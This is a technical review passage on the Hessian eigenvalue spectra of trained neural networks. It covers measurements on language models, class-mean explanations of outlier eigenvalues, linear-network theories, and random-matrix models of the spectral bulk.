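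In a more cautious version of the abstract, on the website of ByteDance's Seed research group, Tang and colleagues write that the power law can often predict generalization "in some occasions" and that sharpness measures "largely fail". This wording is safer because a correlation within a training run is fairly weak evidence. Loss on new data usually falls through most of a run, so any quantity that steadily rises or falls meanwhile will correlate with it. A harder test would compare models that have the same training loss but generalize differently.

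### Language models with 70 and 120 billion parameters

Granziol measured the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of a larger model. The eigenvalues of largest magnitude were negative. The spectrum ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000 on Wikipedia text and from about −72,000 to 24,000 on news text. Granziol calls this strange for a trained model, because moving along a direction of such strong negative curvature should lower the loss a great deal.

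This may be because neither text matches what the model was last trained on. In the 12-billion-parameter model from the previous section, large negative eigenvalues also persisted in larger samples, but only on text from outside the training data.

Some of the 70-billion-parameter model's negative values may also be numerical errors. With a random start vector, a single eigenvalue should have a weight of about one in 70 billion. On news text, the weight is more than 10,000 times smaller for the Ritz value near −71,500 and about five million times smaller for the one near −29,000. Both are probably ghosts, since Granziol ran these probes without reorthogonalization. The value of −82,000 on Wikipedia text has roughly the expected weight and is more credible.

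Granziol and Juarev later measured OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, again with ten Lanczos steps and no reorthogonalization. They used Wikipedia text in sequences of only 64 tokens. This spectrum also had very large negative eigenvalues, which they interpret as evidence that the model had not memorized the text. They call the result only indicative, because they did not know what the model had been trained on and could not repeat the measurement with different amounts of data. They computed the Hessian-vector products with a parameter shift ε of 10⁻⁴, at the bottom of the range that showed clear outliers on their 160-million-parameter model.

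Neither measurement shows how the bulk decays. If the largest eigenvalue is 80,000 in magnitude, ten steps can resolve eigenvalues only down to about 800, or about 3,200 when the spectrum also has large negative values. In each of Granziol's runs, a single Ritz value near zero represents almost all of the 70 billion eigenvalues. If those values were accurate, the average curvature would differ between Wikipedia and news text by a factor of about 10,000. Granziol expects that another random start vector on Wikipedia text would probably give a value much closer to zero.

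Granziol also compared the spectra of a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model on random data and on news text. With random data, all the eigenvalues fell in a limited range, with a peak near zero and no outliers. With news text, the spectrum had outliers, which increased in number as the sample grew, and what Granziol describes as a power-law type of decay. Granziol judged the decay from the shape of the plot and did not fit an exponent. The parameters were the same in both cases, so a heavy tail in this model depends on the data as well as the parameters.

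### A 150-million-parameter language model in detail

The 1,200-step probes of Meterez and colleagues reach much further into the bulk. They trained a 12-layer transformer language model on 3 billion tokens of web text. Its embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to token scores, contain about 10% of the parameters, as in many larger models. A more common vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have raised this share to 40%.

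They trained three copies with batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, and the three runs made about 2.9 million, 46,000 and 2,900 updates. They measured each run after 10%, 50% and 100% of training.

At every checkpoint, they measured the Hessian and its Gauss–Newton term, with and without the preconditioner of Adam, the optimizer they used. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of that parameter's gradients. This is equivalent to rescaling the parameters, so the curvature of the rescaled matrix limits Adam's step size. Even their "raw" matrices include fixed per-layer learning-rate multipliers, so the absolute eigenvalues are not directly comparable with those of other studies.

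In many of these spectra, Meterez and colleagues found a head of larger eigenvalues followed by a power-law tail. For batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum changed shape near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvectors before this break lay largely in the unembedding matrix, while those after it were spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to parameter count. Meterez and colleagues attribute the split's disappearance at batch size 1,024 to Adam's preconditioner, which can cancel the head's larger curvature when batches are large. A break at a particular rank is better evidence for a separate group of large eigenvalues than isolated bars in a histogram are.

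The tail's rank exponents, 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton term and 0.65 for the Hessian, did not depend on batch size or on Adam's preconditioner. Meterez and colleagues compared the curves by shifting them to meet at rank 1 million. The Gauss–Newton curves for all three batch sizes then matched from rank 100,000 to rank 10 million, with or without the preconditioner. The Hessian curves matched less closely.

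Adam's preconditioner does not change the slope, even though it rescales each parameter separately. This may be because the tail eigenvectors are spread over so many parameters that the different scale factors average out.

The comparison extends only to rank 10 million, 6% of the way through the 168 million eigenvalues. Between ranks 100,000 and 10 million, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of 83 if the exponent is 0.96 and by a factor of 20 if it is 0.65. Both factors are less than two orders of magnitude, and the log-normal example in the previous section showed that a power law is hard to tell from other heavy-tailed distributions over a range that small. The match between runs is the stronger result because it does not depend on the tail being an exact power law, but all the runs used the same architecture, model size and training data.

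The difference between exponents of 0.96 and 0.65 affects how much of the trace comes from low-ranked eigenvalues. With an exponent of 0.96, the eigenvalues in each tenfold range of ranks add up to about 1.1 times as much as those in the range before. With 0.65 the ratio is about 2.2, so the positive eigenvalues between ranks 1 million and 10 million add up to more than twice as much as those between 100,000 and 1 million. The residual term may add many small eigenvalues to the Hessian, although the poorer resolution of the Hessian's tail could also explain part of the difference.

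Without the preconditioner, the Hessian and its Gauss–Newton term had spectra with similar heads at every batch size, and their tails agreed best at batch size 1,024. With the preconditioner, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first matrix of each feed-forward block. Meterez and colleagues suggest that some neurons there are nearly inactive, so their gradients are close to zero, and dividing by such small numbers makes the rescaled curvature very large. These outliers would then come mostly from Adam's rescaling, and we could learn little about the loss from them.

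The Gauss–Newton tail is unlikely to be an effect of limited data. Spectra measured on 10 million and 100 million tokens largely agreed, even deep in the tail, whereas a tail that was mainly sampling noise should have shrunk noticeably with the extra data. There is no such check for the Hessian, whose exponent is already less certain.

The spectra also changed little between 50% and 100% of training, although the loss was still falling. The slope of the far tail therefore could not have usefully predicted generalization late in this model's training. This does not directly contradict Tang and colleagues, because a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues could change even when the far tail does not.

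### Comparison of the studies

All the exponents in this table are rank exponents.

| Study | Trained networks | Method | Rank exponent s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagun and colleagues | Small classifiers, from 18 parameters | Exact eigenvalues | Not fitted |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Image classifiers, mostly over 10 million parameters | Lanczos, depth 90 | Not fitted |
| Xie and colleagues | LeNet on MNIST | Fit to about 1,000 largest eigenvalues | 1.009 |
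| Tang and colleagues | Convolutional networks and language models under 1 billion parameters | Power-law analysis | Power law reported |
| Granziol | Language model, 70 billion parameters | Lanczos, depth 10 | Tail not resolved |
| Granziol and Juarev | Language model, about 120 billion parameters | Lanczos, depth 10 | Tail not resolved |
| Meterez and colleagues, Gauss–Newton term | Language model, 168 million parameters | Lanczos, depth 1,200 | 0.96 in the tail |
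| Meterez and colleagues, Hessian | Same model | Lanczos, depth 1,200 | 0.65 in the tail |

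## Why do a few large eigenvalues stand apart?

In a classifier with C classes, the Hessian often has about C outlier eigenvalues, as Sagun and colleagues found in small networks. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers*, attributes these to the grouping of gradients by class. Examples of the same class curve the loss in similar directions, so their shared curvature remains when the Hessian is averaged over examples. Three papers from 2026 instead explain the outliers by the network's depth, the composition of the data, or a hidden symmetry, mostly using models simple enough to solve exactly.

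### How a shared direction gives a large eigenvalue

If random vectors x in 1,000 dimensions are each the sum of a fixed vector m of length 1 and noise with variance 0.01 in every coordinate, the average of xxᵀ over many of them is mmᵀ plus 0.01 times the identity matrix. This matrix has one eigenvalue of 1.01, along m, and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01. Although m accounts on average for only one eleventh of a vector's squared length, its eigenvalue is 101 times as large as the others because the noise is spread over 1,000 directions. Vectors that fall into C groups with different means can produce up to C such large eigenvalues.

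Papyan points out that the Gauss–Newton term is computed without subtracting the mean, although earlier papers had called it a covariance. Subtracting the mean would give a covariance matrix and remove the large eigenvalue.

For softmax outputs, the Gauss–Newton term equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. Written out for one example, this average is

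JᵀAJ = Σ_k δ_kδ_kᵀ, where δ_k = √π_k ∇log π_k.

Each example therefore contributes C vectors, one for each possible label. Only the vector for the correct label is proportional to the example's loss gradient. With squared error, A is the identity and the vectors are the output gradients ∇f_k, so grouping them by output can again give C large eigenvalues.

### Papyan's three levels

Papyan sorts the vectors by the example's true class c and the output k. In a ten-class problem, this gives 100 groups. One group contains the vectors for the output "dog" on all images of cats. When k differs from c, the group's mean is called a cross-class mean. Averaging the nine cross-class means for cats gives the class mean for cats.

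If all classes have equally many examples, the Gauss–Newton term is exactly the sum of four matrices, none of which has negative eigenvalues.

| Matrix | Built from | Maximum rank with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | One mean vector per true class | 10 |
| Cross-class spread | Differences between cross-class means and their class mean | 80 |
| Correct-output means | Groups in which k = c | 10 |
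| Scatter within groups | Differences between examples and their group mean | Set by the number of examples and parameters |

The first three matrices could together produce C² outliers, yet only about C usually dominate. The softmax matrix A = diag(π) − ππᵀ suggests why. Suppose the network assigns probability π_c to the correct class and the same small probability w to every other class. Then A has one eigenvalue of Cπ_cw and C − 2 eigenvalues of w. With ten classes and π_c = 0.99, one eigenvalue is 0.011 and eight are 0.0011.

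The large eigenvalue belongs to the direction that raises the correct output relative to all the others, and the eight small ones belong to directions that move probability between wrong classes. If the output gradients are perpendicular and equally long, that example's Gauss–Newton term has the same ratio of about 10 to 1. If images within a class share their output gradients but different classes have unrelated ones, the whole dataset gives ten large eigenvalues and eighty smaller ones. If all classes shared the same output gradients, there would be only nine nonzero eigenvalues, so "about C" can mean C − 1.

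### Measurements on image classifiers

Papyan trained three standard image classifiers (VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each classifier was trained on each dataset with 20 training-set sizes and 100 learning rates, for a total of 18,000 runs. For each size, Papyan kept the learning rate with the lowest final test error.

The C eigenvalues computed from the class means were close to the C largest eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton term. Computing them requires only the inner products between class means, a 10 × 10 matrix for these datasets. Including the cross-class spread usually changed the top C eigenvalues very little and added a set of smaller ones. The means for the correct outputs were negligible. The scatter within groups makes up the rest of the Gauss–Newton term. The predicted outliers deviated slightly from the measured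 ones, in a way that Papyan describes as well known in random matrix theory.

The true outliers were always at least as large as predicted, as they must be, because adding a matrix without negative eigenvalues cannot lower the eigenvalue at any rank. The small gap between the true and predicted values across architectures, datasets and sample sizes is the informative result.

On ImageNet, the group means clustered by output k early in training and by true class c only later, starting around epoch 10 of 350 for a VGG16 network and epoch 18 of 350 for a ResNet50. The formula for δ_k makes this shift plausible. Early on, the probabilities are nearly equal for every image, so the vectors depend mainly on k. Once the network is confident, every vector for a wrong output contains the same term, −∇f_c. The evidence for this timing is weaker than the eigenvalue comparison because it comes from two-dimensional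 plots of ten randomly chosen classes, made with t-SNE, which distorts distances.

Ghorbani and colleagues found almost no outliers in networks with batch normalization, but Papyan found them in networks that use it. The difference may come from how each study handled the normalization statistics, since Ghorbani and colleagues could make outliers reappear by changing these alone. Papyan later noted in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) that class means produce visible outliers only if they are large enough, so class structure in the gradients is not sufficient for outliers.

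Papyan's decomposition shows which part of the matrix contains the outliers but does not explain why training makes gradients cluster by class. One proposed reason is neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, a classifier's final hidden vectors become nearly identical within each class, and the class averages become equally long and equally far apart. *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) derives a bulk and outliers for each layer's Hessian in a model of this process. The model treats the hidden vectors as free parameters and passes them through linear layers, so it leaves out how a real network computes those vectors from its inputs.

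### Vocabulary tokens as classes

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary. This may explain the head of large eigenvalues in the spectrum that Meterez and colleagues reported. At the two smaller batch sizes, the head contained about as many eigenvalues as there were tokens in their model's vocabulary (8,192). The head lay mostly in the unembedding matrix, which has only about 5% of the parameters.

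Papyan's 2020 paper seems to predict the opposite. It assumes fewer classes than features in the layer under study, and says the bulk-and-outliers pattern would otherwise disappear. In this model the classes are tokens, and there are eight times as many of them as the 1,024 features in each hidden vector.

The unembedding matrix has room for the head, however, because it contains a separate row of 1,024 weights for each token, or 8.4 million weights in all. Two directions confined to different rows are perpendicular even if the hidden vectors behind them are similar. Within the row for token k, the Gauss–Newton term is the average of

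π_k(1 − π_k) hhᵀ,

where h is the final hidden vector. If the hidden vectors that make token k likely have a substantial mean, this average has one large eigenvalue, for the same reason as in the 1,000-dimensional example. One such eigenvalue per row would give a head of about 8,192. This argument ignores curvature between rows, so it explains the approximate size of the head but not its exact eigenvalues.

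Meterez and colleagues connect the head to neural collapse. Complete collapse is impossible in a language model because the same text can continue in several ways. They estimate that the loss of their best runs would level off at about 2.5, or a typical probability of 8% for the correct token. Papyan's image classifiers could become almost certain of their training labels. The row argument requires only a shared mean, so it could hold even if collapse is partial.

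Meterez and colleagues also use neural collapse to explain why the head disappears at batch size 1,024. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it can remove large eigenvalues only if their eigenvectors align with the weight coordinates. They argue that collapse produces this alignment in the unembedding layer.

How much Adam reduces differences in curvature depends on the batch size. In small batches, noise dominates the gradients, and the average squared gradient of a weight is roughly proportional to its curvature. Adam divides by the square root of that average, so a curvature ratio of 10,000 shrinks to 100 and a head remains. In very large batches, Adam can cancel the ratio completely, according to earlier work that Meterez and colleagues cite.

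This explanation applies only to the rescaled matrix. If it is correct, the raw Gauss–Newton term at batch size 1,024 should still have a head of about 8,192 eigenvalues. The evidence also comes from a single vocabulary size. Training the same model with a vocabulary of 4,096 or 16,384 tokens would test whether the size of the head changes with it.

### Depth

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Depth, Not Data* that a gap can appear even when the data is balanced. They study a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, without activation functions. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix M, the product of all the weight matrices, but the loss is still a complicated function of the individual weights.

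The theorem needs strong assumptions. The loss is squared error, and the inputs are whitened, so they are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. The target matrix stretches r directions by the same factor and maps the rest to zero. The initial weights are aligned with the target, and all layers start with the same singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions.

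Once such a network fits its target, the curvature along a parameter step equals the squared size of the resulting change in M. Suppose every layer passes on the r directions it uses without stretching them. There are three cases:

- If the change connects a used input direction to a used output direction, every layer can produce it. A step of length 1 spread equally over the layers moves each by 1/√L. The L contributions add up to √L, so the curvature is L.
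- If the change involves one unused direction, only the first or the last layer can produce it, and the curvature is 1. An unused input direction never gets past the first layer, for example.
- If both directions are unused, no layer can produce the change, and the curvature is 0.

Thus r² eigenvalues equal L. With d inputs and D outputs, another (d + D − 2r)r eigenvalues equal 1, and the rest are zero. Deng and colleagues checked this on a three-layer network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs and r = 4. They found 16 large eigenvalues, each about 3 times the size of the 72 smaller nonzero ones. In simulations with tanh activations, this ratio stayed close to L for depths from 2 to 7.

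The title overstates the result, because the split depends on the target as well as on depth. If the network has equally many inputs and outputs and the target uses all of them, then d = D = r and the second group is empty. Depth sets the size of the gap, and the relation between inputs and labels determines which directions belong to each group. Deng and colleagues claim only that a gap can arise without unbalanced data, and accept that unbalanced data can also cause one.

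The theorem guarantees the gap only if the singular values in a layer differ by a factor of less than L^(1/(2(L−1))), which is 1.41 for two layers and 1.12 for twelve. The permitted range narrows with depth, although Deng and colleagues write that the condition becomes easier to satisfy in deeper networks. This limit does not matter in their setting, because training drives all the relevant singular values to 1. But if the targets stretch some directions more than others, the two groups of eigenvalues could merge.

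### Data

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, also analyse linear networks with squared error, but they allow unequal singular values. They approximate the Hessian by its Gauss–Newton term. If the layers are balanced, so that they share singular values σ_i and their principal directions line up, and the inputs are whitened with variance 1, the eigenvalues are

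λ_ij = Σ_ℓ σ_i^(2(L−ℓ)) σ_j^(2(ℓ−1)),

with one term for each layer ℓ from 1 to L. (They write the sum as a quotient.) Setting σ_i = σ_j = 1 gives L, and setting σ_i = 1 and σ_j = 0 gives 1. These are the two groups of Deng and colleagues, so the "depth" and "data" theories are two uses of the same formula.

Singh and colleagues then relate the singular values to the labels. If a balanced network fits its labels exactly, the largest eigenvalue is

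λ₁ = L α^(1 − 1/L),

where α is the share of examples in the largest class. For a four-layer network and ten equal classes, this gives 0.71. If one class makes up half the data, it gives 2.4.

They tested their formulas on networks with two and four layers, trained on whitened versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted eigenvalues became more accurate as training progressed. The link between λ₁ and the size of the largest class also held with a standard, unbalanced initialization, and held qualitatively with tanh activations. But with raw images, λ₁ no longer varied consistently with the size of the largest class. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so this failure affects most practical cases.

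Their count of nonzero eigenvalues is also too low. They put the maximum at the square of the narrowest layer's width, which is 100 for a deep linear classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs. Such a network can have 7,840 by Deng and colleagues' formula. The extra 7,740 are the smaller nonzero eigenvalues, which come from input directions the network does not use.

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) gives some evidence that such counts carry over to nonlinear networks. It compares the Hessian of a nonlinear network with 410,880 parameters to that of a linear model with only 900 curved directions. With whitened data, the network's 900 leading eigenvectors had almost no overlap with the linear model's flat directions, and the eigenvalues differed noticeably in size on either side of rank 900. The separation was less clean with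 the original data, where some eigenvectors with large eigenvalues could overlap substantially with the flat directions, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' result on raw images. But a count of 900 curved directions does not by itself explain a handful of outliers.

### Symmetry

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking* (Arjevani, 2026) starts from a different property of matrices. A 10 × 10 matrix with 5 in every diagonal entry and 1 everywhere else stays the same however its ten coordinates are reordered. This symmetry forces eigenvalues to repeat, and the matrix has one eigenvalue of 14 and nine of 4. If we add a small symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are at most 0.1 in magnitude, the nine equal eigenvalues generally become nine different ones between 3.9 and 4.1.

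Arjevani argues that trained networks are close to a symmetric configuration in the same sense. The main example is a three-layer ReLU network that classifies points from k Gaussian clusters with random centres. Replacing the centres with the nearest set of perpendicular ones makes the classes interchangeable. In this configuration, one eigenvalue occurs k − 1 times, and only 2k − 1 eigenvalues in total are clearly above zero. Moving the centres back splits the repeated eigenvalue into k − 1 separate outliers.

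The symmetry belongs to the Hessian and arises from the network's derivatives together with the data distribution, so the weights need not look symmetric. For two clusters in the plane, Arjevani obtains the full pattern for a network with 18 parameters, the same number as the smallest network of Sagun and colleagues. Without the final layer's bias terms, the network has 16 parameters, and its Hessian has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal nonzero ones. Restoring the two bias terms splits the largest pair into the two outliers and gives 12 zero eigenvalues, one pair and four single eigenvalues.

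Arjevani objects that class means describe a spectrum after the fact instead of explaining it, and that the Gauss–Newton term is not enough when the residual term is large. A regression example is stronger evidence against any general rule that ties outliers to outputs, because the network has a single output and d Gaussian inputs, yet the number of outliers grows in proportion to d. The example does not contradict Papyan's measurements, which cover only classification, but it shows that outliers can arise without classes.

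There is less evidence from real data. Arjevani trained a three-layer network on MNIST and changed how lengths in parameter space are measured, which changes the eigenvalues much as Adam's rescaling does. The eigenvalues formed narrow bands under a measure that respects the approximate symmetry between digits, but these bands spread into the usual clusters under ordinary lengths. The test covers only the last one or two layers, and the two-layer case required changing to coordinates fitted to the trained network. For a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, Arjevani measured the symmetry of the hidden vectors rather than the Hessian's eigenvalues. The results for a simplified AlexNet and a one-head transformer concern exact solutions chosen by hand.

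### Do the explanations exclude one another?

| Explanation | Number of large eigenvalues | Exact results | Tests on trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means (Papyan) | About C | Decomposition for softmax classifiers with equal classes | Standard image classifiers |
| Token head (Meterez and colleagues) | About the vocabulary size | None | One language model |
| Depth (Deng and colleagues) | r² | Linear networks, whitened inputs | Small networks on simulated data |
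| Label shares (Singh and colleagues) | Depends on the singular values | Linear networks, whitened inputs | Small networks on image data; fails on raw images |
| Symmetry (Arjevani) | C − 1, or proportional to d in a regression | Small ReLU networks at known minima | Last layers of a small MNIST network |

Most of these explanations are compatible. For example, neural collapse connects the explanation based on class means with the one based on symmetry. Arjevani shows, in a simplified model where the hidden vectors are free variables, that reordering classes and examples is a full symmetry of the ordinary Hessian spectrum exactly when collapse is complete and the class means have equal length. The class means are then interchangeable, and the unequal outliers of a real network reflect its distance from that state.

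The clearest conflict is over the number of outliers. For ten equally important classes, r is 10 and the depth theorem gives 100 large eigenvalues, whereas Papyan found about ten dominant ones. Whitening may explain part of the difference. In the linear theories, each large eigenvalue corresponds to a pair of one input direction and one output direction. If the inputs have one dominant direction, as raw images with a nonzero average do, the eigenvalues for the ten pairs that include it can be larger than the rest.

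Depth may widen the gap in the full Hessian, but it can't explain outliers within a single layer's block. The factor of L arises because the layers' contributions add up, so it disappears when the Hessian covers only one layer. In the depth theorem's setting, all the nonzero eigenvalues of one layer's block are equal. Class means, however, can produce outliers within a single layer, as appears to happen in the unembedding head.

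## How do curvature directions that differ between examples produce a bulk?

A large eigenvalue requires a direction along which the loss curves for many examples. Each example's loss can also curve along directions that few others share. Averaging over N examples divides this curvature by about N but doesn't remove it, so thousands of examples can produce thousands of small eigenvalues. A model with one curvature direction per example is enough to show this, and its eigenvalues can be calculated exactly.

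### One direction per example

Suppose that example p curves the loss along a single unit vector u_p, its leading curvature direction, with curvature κ_p ≥ 0. Its per-sample Hessian is κ_p u_p u_pᵀ, and the average over the training set is

H = (1/N) Σ κ_p u_p u_pᵀ.

Zhang and colleagues report that one eigenvalue dominates each per-sample Hessian in the small networks they studied. This assumption holds exactly in some simpler models. *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models* (Liao and Mahoney, 2021) analyses losses that depend on a single output wᵀx, where x is the input and w contains the parameters. Each per-sample Hessian is then the rank-one matrix xxᵀ multiplied by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

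To find the eigenvalues of H, write the vectors √(κ_p/N) u_p side by side as the columns of a matrix B, so that H = BBᵀ. Multiplying in the other order gives K = BᵀB, an N × N matrix with entries

K_pq = √(κ_p κ_q) (u_p·u_q) / N.

K is a Gram matrix, meaning its entries are inner products between vectors. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H. If Kx = λx for some nonzero λ, multiplying both sides by B gives BBᵀ(Bx) = λ(Bx), so Bx is an eigenvector of H with the same eigenvalue. (Bx is nonzero because BᵀBx = λx is nonzero.) The same argument with Bᵀ converts eigenvectors of H into eigenvectors of K.

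For 1,000 examples, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix therefore contains the whole nonzero spectrum, even if the network has 168 million parameters. This spectrum depends only on the curvatures κ_p and the angles between the directions.

### Misalignment leaves the trace unchanged

The diagonal entries of K are κ_p/N, because each u_p has length 1. Their sum, the trace, is the mean of κ_p, whatever the directions are. The angles between the directions affect only the off-diagonal entries. Misalignment can therefore spread the curvature over more eigenvalues, but it cannot change their sum.

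The angles do determine how widely the curvature spreads. If all examples have the same curvature, then

Σ λ_i² / (Σ λ_i)² = the mean of (u_p·u_q)² over all N² pairs,

counting each example paired with itself. When all the directions coincide, this equals 1 and there is one nonzero eigenvalue. When they are all perpendicular, it equals 1/N and there are N equal eigenvalues.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) write in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that sharp directions specific to single examples "largely cancel in the average". Their approximation to the Fisher matrix has no negative curvature, so the curvatures cannot literally cancel. Averaging dilutes them instead. If one of N examples has curvature κ along a direction and the others have none, the average has curvature κ/N there. This dilution is enough for their conclusion that such directions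 end up in a low-curvature background.

### Two examples

For two examples with curvature 1 and an angle φ between their directions, K has diagonal entries ½ and off-diagonal entries ½ cos φ. Its eigenvalues are (1 + cos φ)/2 and (1 − cos φ)/2.

| Angle φ | Larger eigenvalue | Smaller eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The larger eigenvalue belongs to the direction halfway between u₁ and u₂, and the smaller one belongs to the direction u₁ − u₂. The two eigenvalues always sum to 1.

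Angles above 90° add no new cases, because u and −u produce the same matrix uuᵀ. Two examples with opposite leading directions therefore have perfectly aligned leading curvature, whereas opposite gradients cancel when averaged.

### A shared direction and a private one

In a larger dataset, examples can agree in part. Let each leading direction combine a unit vector s, which all examples share, with a private unit vector e_p that belongs to example p alone:

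u_p = √a s + √(1 − a) e_p.

The private vectors are perpendicular to s and to one another. The number a is the squared component along s, and it is also the cosine between the leading directions of any two examples. If every example has curvature κ, then

K = (κ/N) [(1 − a) I + a 11ᵀ],

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the N × N matrix of ones. The matrix of ones has one eigenvalue equal to N, and the rest are zero. K therefore has one eigenvalue of κa + κ(1 − a)/N and N − 1 eigenvalues of κ(1 − a)/N.

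With N = 1,000, κ = 10 and a = 0.7, there is one outlier at 7.003 and 999 eigenvalues at 0.003. The outlier's eigenvector is almost exactly s (its squared component along s is 0.9996). Each of the small eigenvalues is more than 2,000 times smaller than the outlier, but together they make up 30% of the trace, which is the private share 1 − a of every example's curvature.

A value of about 0.7 for a is plausible for image classifiers. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, compared the gradients of a given output on different images and found that they pointed in similar directions, while the gradients of different outputs were nearly perpendicular. This held in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training. In their own random model, they set the average cosine between gradients of the same output to 0.67 to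 match these measurements.

Their model also splits each gradient into a shared part and a part specific to the example. With 300 examples, ten classes and 1,000 parameters, it produced a bulk and nine outliers. The cosine of 0.67 is for output gradients, not leading curvature directions. In their model, the cosine for leading directions is the same as the cosine for output gradients when the examples' leading directions combine the outputs with the same weights, but the two may differ in a real network.

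### Ten classes

Now suppose the 1,000 examples are divided into ten equal classes, each with its own shared direction perpendicular to the other nine. Examples from different classes have perpendicular leading directions, so K splits into ten separate 100 × 100 blocks. Each block has one eigenvalue of 0.703 and 99 of 0.003, so the full spectrum has ten outliers and a bulk of 990 eigenvalues.

The single large eigenvalue that one shared direction produced has split into ten, while the bulk eigenvalues are the same size as before. The class means in the previous section generalize these shared directions.

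The same calculation gives an eigenvalue of 0.003 + 0.007m for a direction shared by m of the 1,000 examples, which is 0.703 for 100 examples, 0.073 for ten and 0.017 for two. Directions therefore range from private to fully shared, and a small eigenvalue may belong to one that a few examples share.

### Private directions in a limited space

Private directions can all be perpendicular only if there are at least as many dimensions as examples. Zhang and colleagues computed Hessians for a layer with 2,500 weights in networks trained on 20,000 images, so the private directions in that layer can't all be perpendicular. A simple way to model the overlap is to draw each private direction at random from the D dimensions perpendicular to s. The typical cosine between two of them is then about 1/√D.

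The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the resulting bulk when D and N are both large. In its standard form, it describes a D × N matrix G of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The nonzero eigenvalues of GGᵀ/N lie between (1 − √(D/N))² and (1 + √(D/N))². The entries of a random unit vector have variance 1/D, so rescaling gives the edges of the bulk in the present model:

λ₋ = κ(1 − a)(1/√N − 1/√D)² and λ₊ = κ(1 − a)(1/√N + 1/√D)².

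Between these edges, the density of eigenvalues is

ρ(λ) = [N / (2πκ(1 − a))] · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ,

and it is zero outside them. If D is larger than N, a further D − N eigenvalues are exactly zero.

The shared direction hardly affects this bulk. It adds κa/N times the matrix of ones, which has rank one, to the Gram matrix. A rank-one addition without negative eigenvalues can raise each eigenvalue no higher than the next larger eigenvalue of the original matrix. The largest eigenvalue has no such limit, so it can leave the bulk while the others stay between the edges.

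With κ(1 − a) = 3 and N = 1,000, as before, the bulk runs from 0.0028 to 0.0032 if D is a million, close to the single value of 0.003 that perpendicular private directions give. It runs from 0.0014 to 0.0052 if D is 10,000, and from 0 to 0.012 if D is 1,000. Overlap between private directions widens the bulk, but its nonzero eigenvalues average about 0.003 in all three cases.

None of these bulks is heavy-tailed. The density falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the upper edge λ₊, and only the outlier lies beyond that edge. When D = N, some eigenvalues come very close to zero, but only about 13% are less than a hundredth of λ₊. Near zero, the density grows as λ^(−1/2), much more slowly than the power laws with exponents near 2 reported for real networks.

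In the language model studied by Meterez and colleagues, the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues fall by a factor of 83 between ranks 100,000 and 10 million. If equally curved private directions were spread evenly over all 168 million dimensions, then by the Marchenko–Pastur law the eigenvalues would fall by less than a factor of 3 between those ranks, for any number of examples large enough to produce 10 million nonzero eigenvalues. Misalignment is enough to produce a bulk, but a heavy tail needs something more, such as unequal curvatures or private directions spread unevenly over the dimensions.

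### How much must examples share?

An outlier separates from the bulk only if the shared part is strong enough. Liao and Mahoney describe the standard case, in which each vector is a fixed mean μ plus independent noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The mean produces a separate eigenvalue when its squared length exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples. For large D and N, the threshold is √(D/N). In terms of the shared component, this becomes

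a/(1 − a) > 1/√(DN).

With N = 1,000 and D = 10,000, a shared component of about 0.0003 is enough. Two random private directions typically have a cosine of 0.01, about 30 times as large, so the shared component would be too small to detect in any one pair of examples. But it has the same sign in every pair, so it accumulates over the dataset. If only one class out of ten shares the direction, the threshold is ten times higher, at about 0.003, which is still small.

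Below the threshold, the outlier merges with the bulk, as Fort and Ganguli point out for their model. With equal curvatures, this is unlikely for the values of *a* near 0.7, which are far above the threshold. But the threshold rises if the example-specific components are concentrated in a few directions, because the bulk then extends further.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) prove more detailed results in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* for a softmax classifier that is linear in its inputs. Each input is one of several fixed means plus Gaussian noise, so the means and the noise are like the shared and private parts above. The curvature varies between examples because it depends on the predicted probabilities. For each class's block of the Hessian, they derive the bulk by combining the Marchenko–Pastur law with the distribution of these curvatures.

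They also follow the spectrum through the first steps of training, when a group of equal outliers splits. One increases, and its eigenvector becomes correlated with the class mean, while the others decrease. The bulk does not change to first order during these steps. These results describe the Hessian on test data, whose inputs are independent of the trained parameters.

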